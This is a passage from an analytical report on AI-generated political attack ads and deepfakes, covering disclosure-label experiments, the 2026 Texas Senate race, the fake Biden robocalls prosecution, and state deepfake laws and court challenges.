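If recognised fakes still hurt their targets, an AI label probably won't protect those targets much. The closest direct test, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, supports this. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, and the messages shifted their opinions by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as AI-generated or as the work of a human expert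 did not change this effect, although most participants believed the label. But these were written arguments, which can be just as good whoever wrote them. A label on a video tells viewers something more important, that the scene never happened.

Notices may help more with memory. People sometimes remember a deepfake as real footage, or real footage as a deepfake, and *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that labels help people keep the two apart. The labels worked best for viewers who disliked the speaker, and those viewers are the most likely to welcome a damaging clip. The paper also cites earlier work in which warnings about deepfakes led people to assume that all the videos were fake.

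The evidence that a notice hurts the sponsor is stronger. In the experiment with a fictional mayoral candidate, the consultants' foundation recorded viewers' reactions moment by moment. Approval fell sharply when the notice came on screen. Campaigns and Elections reports that this happened even when the ad contained no AI, so viewers were reacting to the notice and not to anything odd about the footage. They also paid closer attention after seeing it. People who were more familiar with technology lost less trust.

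Trust fell when the notice was in larger type, while many viewers did not notice the smaller version. Sponsors who have to label an ad therefore have a strong incentive to use faint letters, as the NRSC did on its Talarico video. The consultants' association has an interest in this finding because its members would like fewer labelling rules, but its result agrees with that of academics who have no such interest.

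Scott Babwah Brennen and his colleagues at New York University tested ads for invented candidates in an online experiment, which Brennen described to Marketplace. When an attack ad carried a notice disclosing the use of AI, the notice hurt the candidate who ran the ad more than the candidate it attacked. "The candidate who was attacked was actually rated more trustworthy," Brennen said in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. That comparison is less striking by itself, because people often rate an ordinary attacker below the target too. The researchers call the additional harm from the notice a "backfire effect". Participants from both parties nevertheless wanted notices on every ad that used AI, even when the use was harmless.

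FiftyPlusOne suggests another drawback. If a notice makes viewers distrust the whole message, an AI video of Talarico singing about transgender children could make them more sceptical that he holds those views, and a later, more sober ad making the same charge would have a harder time persuading them. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't fit well with the finding that people think less of a politician after a clip they don't believe.

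The New York University result seems to contradict Jungherr and colleagues, who found no penalty, probably because the participants differed in how much they already knew. Brennen's participants had never heard of the candidates, so an AI notice was a large part of the information they had, while Jungherr's were judging parties they already knew well. Real candidates fall somewhere in between. If so, an AI attack is riskiest for a little-known candidate in a primary, where party loyalty doesn't help, and safest for a well-known party's candidate in a general election. Nobody has tested this directly.

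AI ads may also be less effective than human-made ones. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ipsos and two Syracuse University professors tested 10 AI-made and 10 human-made commercials on 3,000 American consumers. The AI ads scored about 14% lower on short-term effectiveness, although only a quarter of viewers could identify one with any confidence. They did best when the message was direct and worst when it depended on a story. The commercials were for brands, not politicians, so the results may not apply to attack ads, which usually have a direct message.

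### The AI ads against Talarico

The 2026 Texas Senate race is the obvious place to look for these effects outside the laboratory. Three kinds of sponsor used AI to attack Talarico, and he won.

The NRSC's video of Talarico reading his old tweets came first, in March. In June Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads over several days. One was the "My Favorite Things" parody. Another showed Talarico as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary", and a third showed him unrolling a welcome mat at the border to cheers from tattooed men with guns. Talarico had said the border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door", but Tuquero found that the ad left out the lock. The group announced a six-figure budget for the parody, and by 22 June its ads had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times.

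In August another AI ad showed Talarico as a doctor about to operate on a small child. Paxton's campaign also made an AI ad, according to Texas Standard's *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad*. By the autumn Talarico's campaign was making ads about the AI ads.

In one ad, Talarico walks through a dark warehouse full of televisions playing the Republican attacks. He denies that he is a member of the Chinese Communist Party or supports sex change surgery for children, then says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is "bad enough". Another of his ads, about data centres, carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Shuham describes this as a wider Democratic strategy, in which candidates mostly avoided AI ads and presented the Republican ones as proof that Republicans don't care about the truth.

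The strategy is meant to create the backlash that Jungherr and colleagues did not find. Their participants read about the deception once, in a neutral paragraph, whereas Texans heard about it repeatedly from the victim, who named the culprit. But rebuttals also use up airtime. Talarico spent part of an ad repeating the accusations against him when he could have talked about himself.

Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) collects some of the angry reactions to the doctor ad. But people who call for jail time over an ad were probably not going to vote for the campaign's candidate, so their anger is poor evidence that the ad lost Paxton any votes.

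### Why the result in Texas can't measure backlash

*How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Talarico won by 12 points. His win alone does not show that the AI ads failed or backfired.

The margin of victory doesn't show how the ads affected the race. To use invented numbers, if the ads cost Talarico 2 points on balance, he would have won by 14 without them. If they cost Paxton 2 points, Talarico would have won by 10 without them. If they took 5 points from each, Talarico would have won by 12 with or without them, and the margin would show neither the damage nor the equally large backlash. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the ads, which a single election can't show.

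The two sides spent a combined $560 million, making it the most expensive Senate race in US history. Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026 ads* (2026) uses federal filings to show that Talarico's campaign had raised $146.3 million by mid-October and Paxton's $22.3 million, while outside groups had reported $220.9 million against Talarico and $98.7 million against Paxton. A six-figure buy for an ad showing a singing Talarico is less than 0.2% of the combined spending, so even a very effective ad's influence would be hard to detect.

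Paxton was also an unusual opponent. One of Talarico's ads reminded voters that Paxton's own party had impeached him. Elon Musk, who had put at least $224 million behind Paxton, was a target too. About a month before the election, Talarico caught flu and was away from public events for nearly two weeks. Paxton's campaign spread a rumour that he was in a mental health facility in Ohio, which the facility denied within hours. Talarico's chief strategist, Andrew Mamo, told Mesa that the campaign's answer was to "be normal" and not to engage, though winning strategists tend to credit their own strategy. The rumour seems to have been the most dramatic attack of the race, and it spread through posts and mock missing-person posters.

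### What the post-election verdicts rest on

In September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote for the broadcaster NPR, in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, that it was still unclear whether the ads would turn out voters. By the end of November, NPR had published Javaid's (2026) *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Javaid's argument starts with the election results. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and then lost up and down the ballot, while Talarico, one of the most frequently deepfaked candidates, won.

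These facts support the headline that AI ads "didn't sway voters" only in a modest sense. The ads did not save the party that relied on them, which is a reason to doubt that such ads decide elections. Experiments are consistent with this, since they find that the damage from recognised fakes mostly fades within a week. But an election result doesn't measure the ads' effect on voters, so it can't show that they had none.

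A national comparison has the same problem as the Texas one, and a second one. So few of the AI ads came from Democrats that comparing candidates who used AI attacks with those who didn't is nearly the same as comparing Republicans with Democrats. The Republicans also held the White House, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, so any effect of the ads is mixed up with that swing.

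Comparing Republicans only with one another would remove the effect of the swing, but the comparison would still be biased because candidates attack more when they are behind. If trailing Republicans were the most likely to try AI attacks, their results would look worse than those of Republicans who didn't, even if every ad had helped a little. The same caution applies to Andrew Cuomo, who lost the 2025 race for mayor of New York. FiftyPlusOne mentions the criticism he received for his AI ads about Zohran Mamdani, but he was behind for most of the race.

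A campaign or outside group could produce better evidence by choosing at random which districts or media markets see an AI attack, as Lamberti did with leaflets in Italy, and comparing the votes afterwards. It could also randomly vary whether the ad uses AI or conventional footage to make the same charge, which would isolate how much AI adds to the damage and to the backlash. Researchers could make this second comparison now, in a survey experiment with the actual Talarico ads and voters who know who he is.

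The losing side doesn't seem to have taken the result as proof of backlash. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try. They have a reason to protect a tool they have invested in, and some of them may never have judged the ads by votes alone. FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos are mainly for online influencers who already support the candidate, and that they bring in followers, donations and national attention. If so, a campaign could rationally keep making AI attacks that persuade nobody, as long as the backlash stays small.

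## How the risk of being identified changes what actors do

A candidate can keep the backlash small by letting someone else run the attack. Under the rule described earlier, attacking beats self-promotion only when voters are unlikely enough to trace the attack to the campaign. An outside group can lower that chance even though its name appears in the ad and anyone who thinks about it can work out which candidate the ad helps.

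### How well an unfamiliar sponsor protects the candidate

Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without consequence*, ran three experiments in which people watched the same negative ad with different sponsors. Candidates benefited when a party ran the attack for them, and benefited more when an independent group did. Dowling and Wichowsky think the most likely reason is that many voters do not connect candidates with ads from parties and groups. Brooks and Murov (2012) reached a similar conclusion about attack ads by unknown groups. Backlash therefore depends on whether voters connect the ad to the candidate, and many don't, even when the connection is on the public record.

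In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) tested the notices that tell viewers who paid for an ad. They recruited 2,020 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them read about an invented state senate race. Participants rated the incumbent and his challenger, watched a professionally made ad accusing the incumbent of rewarding companies that moved jobs abroad and of raising his own pay, and then rated both men again. The ads differed only in the notice at the end.

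Every version of the ad hurt Erickson. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. The ad did the least damage when the notice said that Cook had approved it. When the notice named an unfamiliar group, "USA Forward", the ad did about as much damage as it did with no notice. This supports an assumption behind the earlier calculation, that an attack stays effective when voters don't know who is behind it. A candidate who openly approves an attack may lose in two ways, because viewers discount the charge and also think less of the candidate making it.

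Naming the group's donors removed some of its advantage. When a notice listed four donors and the sums they had given, from $1.1 million to $3 million, Erickson kept about as much support as when Cook signed the ad. An earlier experiment, reported in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013), also found that people supported the attacked candidate more after learning who had funded an unknown group. A notice that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors" had little effect, possibly because viewers didn't notice it.

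The result for donors is weaker than it sounds, because support for Erickson was significantly higher with the donor list than with the "does not disclose" notice, but not significantly higher than with the ordinary group notice. The ad's criticism of "special interests" may also have made everyone suspicious of outside money, whatever the notice said.

Even if the effect is real, much of the harm from disclosure falls on the group. Participants rated USA Forward lowest when they saw its donors, but such a group is not on the ballot, and its organisers can start another under a different name. The donors might mind disclosure more than the organisers do, especially if they also sell things to the public.

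Some American nonprofits that buy political ads do not have to name their donors. According to figures that Dowling and colleagues cite, nonprofits that kept their donors secret were on the winning side in 63% of the 2014 state races they spent money on, compared with just under half for independent groups in general. That is weak evidence that secrecy wins elections, since these groups may have been better at picking races their side was going to win.

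### Who has a reputation to protect

The sponsorship experiments studied voters, whereas Daepp and colleagues asked people who make political content, and people who try to counter it, what holds makers back. They interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around the election of 13 January 2024 and 37 in India that June, just after voting ended, for a total of 64 hours.

In Taiwan, the researchers spoke to fact-checkers, officials, journalists and others who track manipulation. In India, they also spoke to influencers, political consultants, advertisers and founders of AI firms. Almost everything they learned first-hand about makers' motives therefore comes from India.

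Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and founded the marketing firm Scroll Back Studios, said that at 21 he had wondered about making "a quick buck". He decided against it because the industry is small and he expected to stop getting work if anyone caught him doing something "shady". His page had taken years to build and had led to his marketing career, and he could have lost both over a single payment if the deception had been exposed.

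Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a synthetic media maker, stopped work for a while after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna became national news and Modi said deepfakes should be banned. Jadoun thought his business was over. He and other technologists later published a pledge to be open about using AI, and he began putting a visible watermark on his videos. Like several other interviewees, he worried about both the law and his reputation, so it is hard to say how much each concern contributed to these changes.

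These interviews are better evidence of why some people hold back than of how many do. Someone who agrees to talk to researchers, sometimes under their own name, probably has a reputation they care about. A consultant who had secretly forged a rival's confession would have had good reason to decline, or to leave out the forgery if he did take part.

American campaigns have also worried about their reputations. Tuquero mentions a November 2025 study in which campaigns and other political actors were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public. By the following spring, there were signs that this wariness was fading, possibly because campaigns had seen that the first to use AI openly suffered little damage to their reputations.

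### Accounts that cost nothing to abandon

The owner of an anonymous account has much less to lose, because they can change the name, delete the old posts and start again. Social media sites also show visitors very little about what an account did before. Content farms care somewhat about their past because it affects the price they can charge. One person Daepp and colleagues interviewed had hired an operation to post comments on her behalf, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed, so her supposed supporters were no longer believable. But a farm can usually avoid this by deleting the old posts before it sells its services.

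Concern for reputation restrains campaigns less because they can hire these operations. A party that would never post a forged video on its own page can pay a content farm or an influencer to spread it, or send it directly to voters through encrypted messaging apps. The campaign still has a lot to lose, but only if someone discovers the payment, as sometimes happens. One example is the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

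AI makes the link harder to find. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that fact-checkers and journalists used to recognise paid campaigns on Twitter because the posts were so alike, but that captions from ChatGPT vary enough to make the posts look spontaneous. He was talking about promoting a hashtag, which needn't be an attack, but the technique would work equally well for one. So *q* in the rule can fall even if nobody has become better at forging video.

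The reverse also seems to happen when a tool ties users to their real names. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs after it introduced a fee of about a dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues think the payment details, which linked each user to an identified account, mattered more than the fee itself. That is plausible, but entering a card number also puts off many people with nothing to hide. Some users may also have switched to free software, and technologists in India described running open-source models on their own computers to get around restrictions on commercial ones.

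### Why scams and sexual deepfakes spread anyway

Deepfake attacks on politicians were rarer than expected in 2024, but fake adverts using famous faces and sexual deepfakes spread widely in Taiwan, India and elsewhere. The same software can make all three, and they spread on many of the same platforms. Daepp and colleagues conclude that the technology's cost and quality can't explain why the political attacks were rare.

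One explanation for why some actors use generative AI to attack others is how little they risk if they are identified. A scammer is already committing a crime, so using AI adds hardly any risk. People who make sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or unenforced. Neither group needs a good reputation, whereas a consultant or influencer who wants work after an election does.

Scammers may not mind if a fake looks fake, because sceptical people ignore it and those who reply are the ones most likely to send money, which saves the scammer time. An obvious fake can hurt a political campaign, however, because sceptics can vote and some of them will tell their friends what the campaign did.

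The rewards differ as well as the risks, which weakens the comparison. A scammer can profit from a single victim, but a forged video of a candidate has to change thousands of votes to matter, and its maker may never know whether it did. Even if nobody had feared for their reputation, the poor rewards might have kept political deepfakes rare.

Daepp and colleagues cite research in which members of online communities that make sexual deepfakes also worried about legal consequences. The Indian Deepfaker refused pornographic requests as well as political forgeries. A business that operates under its own name seems to avoid both kinds of work, which fits the idea that the maker's position matters more than the type of fake.

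### Named candidates who attacked anyway

If the risk of being identified were the main restraint on AI attacks, American candidates would leave them to outside groups. Solender describes ads from autumn 2026 that allow a rough test of this.

| Target | Who ran the ad | What the AI scenes show | How the ad mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff, Georgia senator | Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC | Ossoff getting beauty treatments | It doesn't |
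| Abdul El-Sayed, Senate candidate in Michigan | Front Line Action, a super PAC | A fabricated family photo, and a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken notices |
| Kathy Hochul, governor of New York | Bruce Blakeman's own campaign | In one ad, Hochul at an upscale dinner and outside a police precinct | On-screen text introduces it as AI's idea of a "truthful" Hochul ad |
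| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Stacy Garrity's own campaign | A synthetic Shapiro talking about taxes, abortion and data centres | The synthetic Shapiro announces it |

The first two ads are roughly what the theory predicts. Neither sponsor was asking for votes, so viewers who disliked the ads had no direct way to punish the sponsors. The Ossoff ads made fun of how much his campaign had reportedly paid for styling, and contrasted his pretty talk with what they called his "ugly record". Ossoff said they should come down immediately. Front Line Action defended its ad to CNN as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements".

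The other two don't fit. Blakeman and Garrity were both challenging sitting governors, and their own campaigns released the ads, so the source was known. In Garrity's ad, a synthetic Shapiro says he fast-tracked data centres "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions". A Shapiro spokesman called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit". Blakeman's campaign also ran a gentler ad, in which the Tooth Fairy can't afford to leave money for children in Hochul's New York.

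Being identified did not deter these two campaigns, presumably because they expected to gain more than the backlash would lose them. Challengers in a general election can reasonably expect this, since Jungherr and colleagues found almost no penalty for parties whose candidates deceived people with AI.

Both campaigns also made the use of AI part of the joke, so neither had much to fear from someone revealing it. It is less embarrassing for a sponsor to be identified with an obvious fake than to be caught using a secret one. Garrity's ad could still do harm, because Shapiro never made that boast on camera and some viewers may remember the accusation but not the joke.

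Georgia and New York allow a closer comparison, because in each state one politician faced AI attacks from both an opponent's campaign and outside groups. Nearly a year before the super PAC's autumn ads, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for Ossoff's seat, released its own video of a synthetic Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake*. In New York, Solender reports that Blakeman's campaign and the super PACs allied with him both used AI against Hochul repeatedly. Both campaigns could clearly have left such attacks to outside groups, but neither felt it had to.

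A super PAC's name on an ad is poor evidence that the candidate was hiding, because often the groups simply have the money. Between 28 September and 11 October 2026, outside groups accounted for 72% of ad spending in Michigan's Senate race, while the Republican candidate's own campaign spent less than $1 million of the nearly $50 million total, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. In Ohio, the Republican campaign spent about $10,000 in a fortnight when spending totaled $100 million. Relying on outside groups also means Republicans pay more per ad, says Travis Ridout of the project. Any protection a candidate gets from a group's name is partly a side effect of how American elections are funded.

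Some attacks that candidates make under their own names backfire badly. *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect* (Kight, 2026) describes an ad by Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, that featured the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton. Politicians in both parties objected, and he defended the ad before taking it off the air. In one internal Republican poll, Acton's lead grew by 6 points after the ad ran. That is about twice the backlash assumed in the earlier example, though internal polls that reach reporters may be unreliable and other events in the race may have contributed.

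Kight does not describe the Acton ad as AI-made, so voters probably objected to its use of a family quarrel. The comparison with Blakeman's Tooth Fairy suggests that a candidate's name on an ad deters only when the candidate's potential voters would find the content shameful. Using AI may not be enough by itself. Republicans also worried that the reaction would hurt Jon Husted, their Senate candidate in Ohio, who had not made the ad. A campaign deciding whether to attack will probably give little weight to harm to somebody else.

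Candidates find it harder to avoid blame from other politicians than from voters, since politicians know who is allied with whom. In Michigan, the Democratic congresswoman Haley Stevens withdrew her support for El-Sayed after a dispute over an ad that she called antisemitic, then endorsed his Republican opponent days before the election. El-Sayed had disavowed the ad, which suggests his campaign hadn't made it, but that didn't regain her support.

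### A foreign operation in Taiwan

Voters have the least power to hold foreign governments accountable. Taiwanese interviewees described waves of AI-reworded posts after a mistranslated government alert about a satellite flying over the island reported a missile launch. Videos with AI-generated news anchors also multiplied on YouTube just before the election. The interviewees believed foreign states were active in this kind of manipulation.

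They traced it mostly by finding behaviour that did not fit real Taiwanese users. Ethan Tu, for example, suspected accounts that argued in two languages at once because he knew how people behave on PTT, a forum he had founded. PTT also shows users' IP addresses, which roughly show where a post came from. AI translation has weakened an older clue, mistakes in traditional characters. Audrey Tang, the digital minister, said that manipulation with AI "scales across cultures", so the same operators can work in several countries without hiring fluent writers in each.

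Methods like these can show that accounts are fake and probably run from abroad, but they rarely identify a person or an office. Other checks show even less about the source. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake because media around the world would have reported real remarks of that kind. That was enough to warn voters about the video, but it didn't show who had made it.

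Better tracing might not have deterred the operators anyway. Daepp and colleagues found no sign that concern for reputation or fear of prosecution restrained states, and they argue that content farms are similarly unrestrained in countries that have no extradition treaty or don't want to prosecute. A foreign government has no votes to lose in Taiwan, so its *b* and *L* in the rule are close to zero, and the chance of being traced hardly affects its choice.

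Such a government still has a reason to hide, because posts meant to look like the opinions of ordinary Taiwanese people lose most of their value once readers know they aren't. Exposure could also hurt the party the government was trying to help, if voters resent the interference. So publicising an operation quickly can limit its damage, even though the people running it go unpunished and can open new accounts the next day.

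## Laws, platform rules and professional norms

Exposure hurts an attacker more when someone can also punish them. In the earlier rule, *L* is the punishment, which deters attackers only if they expect someone to impose and collect it. The best-documented American test is the January 2024 phone call that imitated President Biden, because investigators found the man behind it within weeks and he admitted responsibility.

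### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a robocall in which a voice like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, reconstructed the scheme from emails, payment records and an interview. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because it is Biden's catchphrase.

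Kramer emailed the script on the Saturday morning to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, and had two versions of the recording back within about 75 minutes. Carpenter made them with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software for $1, and Kramer's father paid him $150 through Venmo, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. The next evening a call-broadcasting firm dialled 9,581 numbers.

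Kramer made the calls display someone else's phone number. He looked through public campaign finance filings and picked a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The recording told people to ring that number if they wanted no more calls. The former chair complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

Investigators then traced the calls back through the phone companies. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of them. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer. In a subpoena response dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life named a sister company, Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. Carpenter went to NBC News later that month with text messages, call logs and payment records.

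Investigators could find Kramer without analysing the AI voice because every company in the chain knew its own customer, and US law already obliged them to answer questions about illegal calls. The same recording posted from a throwaway social media account would have been much harder to trace, so the speed of the investigation was due more to the use of telephones than to the use of AI.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call, under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids showing a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call is about. The fine was therefore for using someone else's phone number, not for imitating someone else's voice. The FCC had separately confirmed on 8 February that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls also cover AI voices.

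State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He told the jury he had meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI. The jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Phillips's campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer said his client had not known about the plan, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

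The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued Kramer, who never appeared in court, and won. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that an acquittal does not block such a claim, because a civil court applies different statutes and requires less proof. It recommended $7,500 for each voter, three times the basic damages under federal telephone law and two state election laws. All three had realised that the call was fake and voted anyway. The judge adopted the sums in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 and had also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

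Kramer may never have to pay the larger sum, the FCC fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T*, a dispute about phone companies' handling of customers' location data. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that an unpaid FCC fine is only an initial finding. The Justice Department has to sue, and a court then hears the case from the beginning without deferring to the commission. The FCC fined Kramer under the same statute, so nobody can force him to pay unless the department sues him and wins.

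The money Kramer has paid so far would not by itself deter another consultant, but he also faced 11 felony charges, and anyone hiring him can look up his name. The companies that carried his calls were less able to hold out. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, and Life and Voice Broadcasting settled with the voters. Morgan Lewis points out that companies that need the FCC's licences and approvals often prefer to settle. Since future fake calls will also need a carrier, phone carriers are probably the easiest companies in the chain to deter.

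### What state laws forbid

None of the laws used against Kramer was written for AI, but Gueorguieva and colleagues list 26 states that enacted a law on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025. Texas and Minnesota ban certain deceptive content, and the other 24 require a notice that the content is AI-made or manipulated. New Hampshire passed its notice law in August 2024, about six months after the calls.

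| State | Rule | When it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Bans deceptive deepfake videos meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota (2023) | Bans deceptive deepfakes | From 90 days before a nominating convention | Up to 90 days and $1,000 for a first offence, up to five years for a second |
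| Wisconsin (2024) | Requires a notice on AI content in political messages, deceptive or not | Any time | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| Colorado (2024) | Requires a notice on deceptive deepfakes | 90 days before | At least 10% of what the sponsor paid to advertise them |
| California (2024) | Requires a notice on deceptive content | 120 days before to 60 days after | The candidate can sue for damages |
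| North Dakota (2025) | Requires a notice | Any time | None listed |

Most of these penalties are small compared with an advertising budget. A group that spends $500,000 on airtime would barely notice Wisconsin's $1,000 penalty, while Colorado's formula would cost it at least $50,000. Colorado also requires the file to carry data naming the AI tool and the time of creation, which would help people trace it.

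Jail terms are more worrying for an individual, but the laws that impose them tend to be narrow. The Texas law covers only video, so it would not apply to a phone call like Kramer's. It also applies only in the 30 days before an election, so the AI ads that Republican groups released against James Talarico in March, June and August 2026 came too early for the November vote. Prosecutors must also prove intent to deceive, which the sponsor of a labelled or plainly absurd video could reasonably deny.

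Many of the laws, including those of Michigan and New Mexico, also exempt satire and parody. Legislators had good reason to include the exemption, since American courts strongly protect ridicule of public figures. But if a sponsor can avoid legal trouble by making the fake obvious or adding a notice, *L* is lower for open mockery than for hidden forgery. The law gives campaigns no reason to replace attacks with self-promotion. Most of the well-known AI ads of 2026 fit the incentive to mock openly, although sponsors had other reasons to make them funny.

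The states also differ in who can bring a case. The state elections authority can in Wisconsin, and the candidate can in Idaho. Michigan adds the person shown in the content and groups that represent deceived voters, and California has let any registered voter ask a court to stop unlawful campaign material. Narrower rules leave enforcement to people who may be busy or uninterested, but wider ones make it easier for rivals to file complaints as a campaign tactic.

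Hardly anyone has enforced these laws so far. Stewart and Littau found no prosecutions or lawsuits under the 2019 Texas and California laws in the four years that followed (*The Right to Lie with AI?*). Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the lack of cases leaves it unclear which uses of AI the laws cover.

### What the courts have blocked

American courts give political speech the strongest protection, and that protection covers a good deal of false speech. The central case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a local water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, a lie that Congress had made a crime. Six Supreme Court justices found the law unconstitutional. Four of them reasoned that a lie loses protection only when it causes a recognised harm, as fraud and perjury do, and that the usual remedy for a false statement is a true one.

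Lower courts then struck down three older state laws against lying in campaigns, in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Ohio. They applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than necessary. The judges accepted that fair elections are a compelling purpose but objected to how the laws worked in practice. In Massachusetts, a candidate who disliked his opponent's brochures applied for a criminal complaint two weeks before the vote, then suggested at a press conference that she could go to jail for them. No court could have settled the question before election day, so the accusation did damage whether or not it had merit.

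That objection applies fully to a deepfake posted in the last week of a campaign. The problem is partly one of speed, which an American law with a deadline like Brazil's 72 hours would address. But a judge would still have to decide within three days whether political speech was false, which the *Alvarez* line of cases discourages.

In 2024 California required notices on deceptive AI content about candidates, in type as large as the largest text on the screen and visible throughout the video. The creator of a parody video on X sued. In the video, a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself the "ultimate diversity hire". A federal judge found that a notice of the required size could fill the whole screen and obscure the joke. He blocked the law before the November election, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025.

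Stewart and Littau expect most bans, and most court orders to take content down, to fail in the same way. They are more hopeful about notices, because the Supreme Court has accepted rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. A modest notice gives viewers a fact without changing the message. But notice laws, though the easiest to defend in court, may do little to deter sponsors. Experiments described earlier suggest that a notice reduces trust in the sponsor somewhat, and that viewers can easily miss a small one.

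They also doubt that the time windows will survive in court. The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision struck down limits on political spending by companies and unions in the 30 or 60 days before a vote, and the majority was not persuaded by the limits' short duration. The argument is plausible, but a court could distinguish the two situations because the earlier law restricted true speech as well as false. The 2024 California ruling rested mostly on the law's burden and breadth.

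### The missing federal rule

No federal statute deals specifically with AI in campaign ads. In 2024, the FCC proposed that political ads on television and radio disclose their use of AI. That September, the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, decided not to write an AI rule. It said that an existing ban on campaigns fraudulently pretending to speak for another candidate applies whatever technology they use. That ban would do little about most of the ads in this report. For example, an ad that names the National Republican Senatorial Committee as its sponsor does not pretend to come from Talarico's campaign, even if it shows a synthetic Talarico speaking.

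In October 2026 Shontel Brown, a Democratic member of the House from Ohio, introduced a bill to require a spoken or written notice, or an "AI" symbol modelled on the copyright sign, on altered video or audio of candidates. A national rule would cover states that have no law. Georgia's lower house passed a bill in 2024 with a minimum sentence of two years for AI content made to manipulate an election. One of its supporters in the state senate played colleagues a deepfake of two opponents endorsing the bill, to argue that nobody has a right to use their voices that way, but the senate let the bill die. Georgia is not among the 26 states that Gueorguieva and colleagues list, and the super PAC ads there that showed Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments carried no AI notice.

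The autumn 2026 attack on Abdul El-Sayed, by contrast, ran in Michigan, which requires a notice. It carried both a written and a spoken one, as would be expected if disclosure laws work. But Stacy Garrity's synthetic Josh Shapiro was also identified as synthetic in Pennsylvania, which does not require a notice, and the committee's Talarico ad was labelled in Texas, whose law is a ban rather than a notice requirement. Four ads cannot settle whether the laws produce labels. Comparing the labelled share of the Wesleyan Media Project's AI ads in states with and without a law would be a fairly simple check, but the project's published figures do not include that comparison.

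### Do the laws change how much AI candidates use?

Gueorguieva and colleagues ran the only large test of the state laws. They used the AI scores described earlier, which run from 0 to 1, to compare candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect. They adjusted for changes that affected every state in a given year, and for party, funding, incumbency and whether the race was a special election.

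Across all offices, the researchers found no overall link between having a law and the amount of AI content (estimated difference −0.018, 95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023). The estimate for federal candidates was −0.035, with an interval that just excludes zero, while the intervals for state and municipal candidates included zero. The researchers call the federal reduction modest and warn that these differences are descriptive and are not evidence that the laws changed what candidates did.

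That warning should be taken seriously because a before-and-after comparison needs candidates from both periods, and nearly all the federal candidates in the dataset ran in November 2024. Only 18 ran in other years, all in special elections for House seats. A state whose law did not change between such an election and November 2024 adds nothing to the estimate, so the federal result must come from a few races.

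The size of the drop is also hard to believe. House candidates in 2024 averaged a score of about 0.06. If the two measures are comparable, a drop of 0.035 would mean the laws had cut AI content by more than half, although nobody seems to have been enforcing them.

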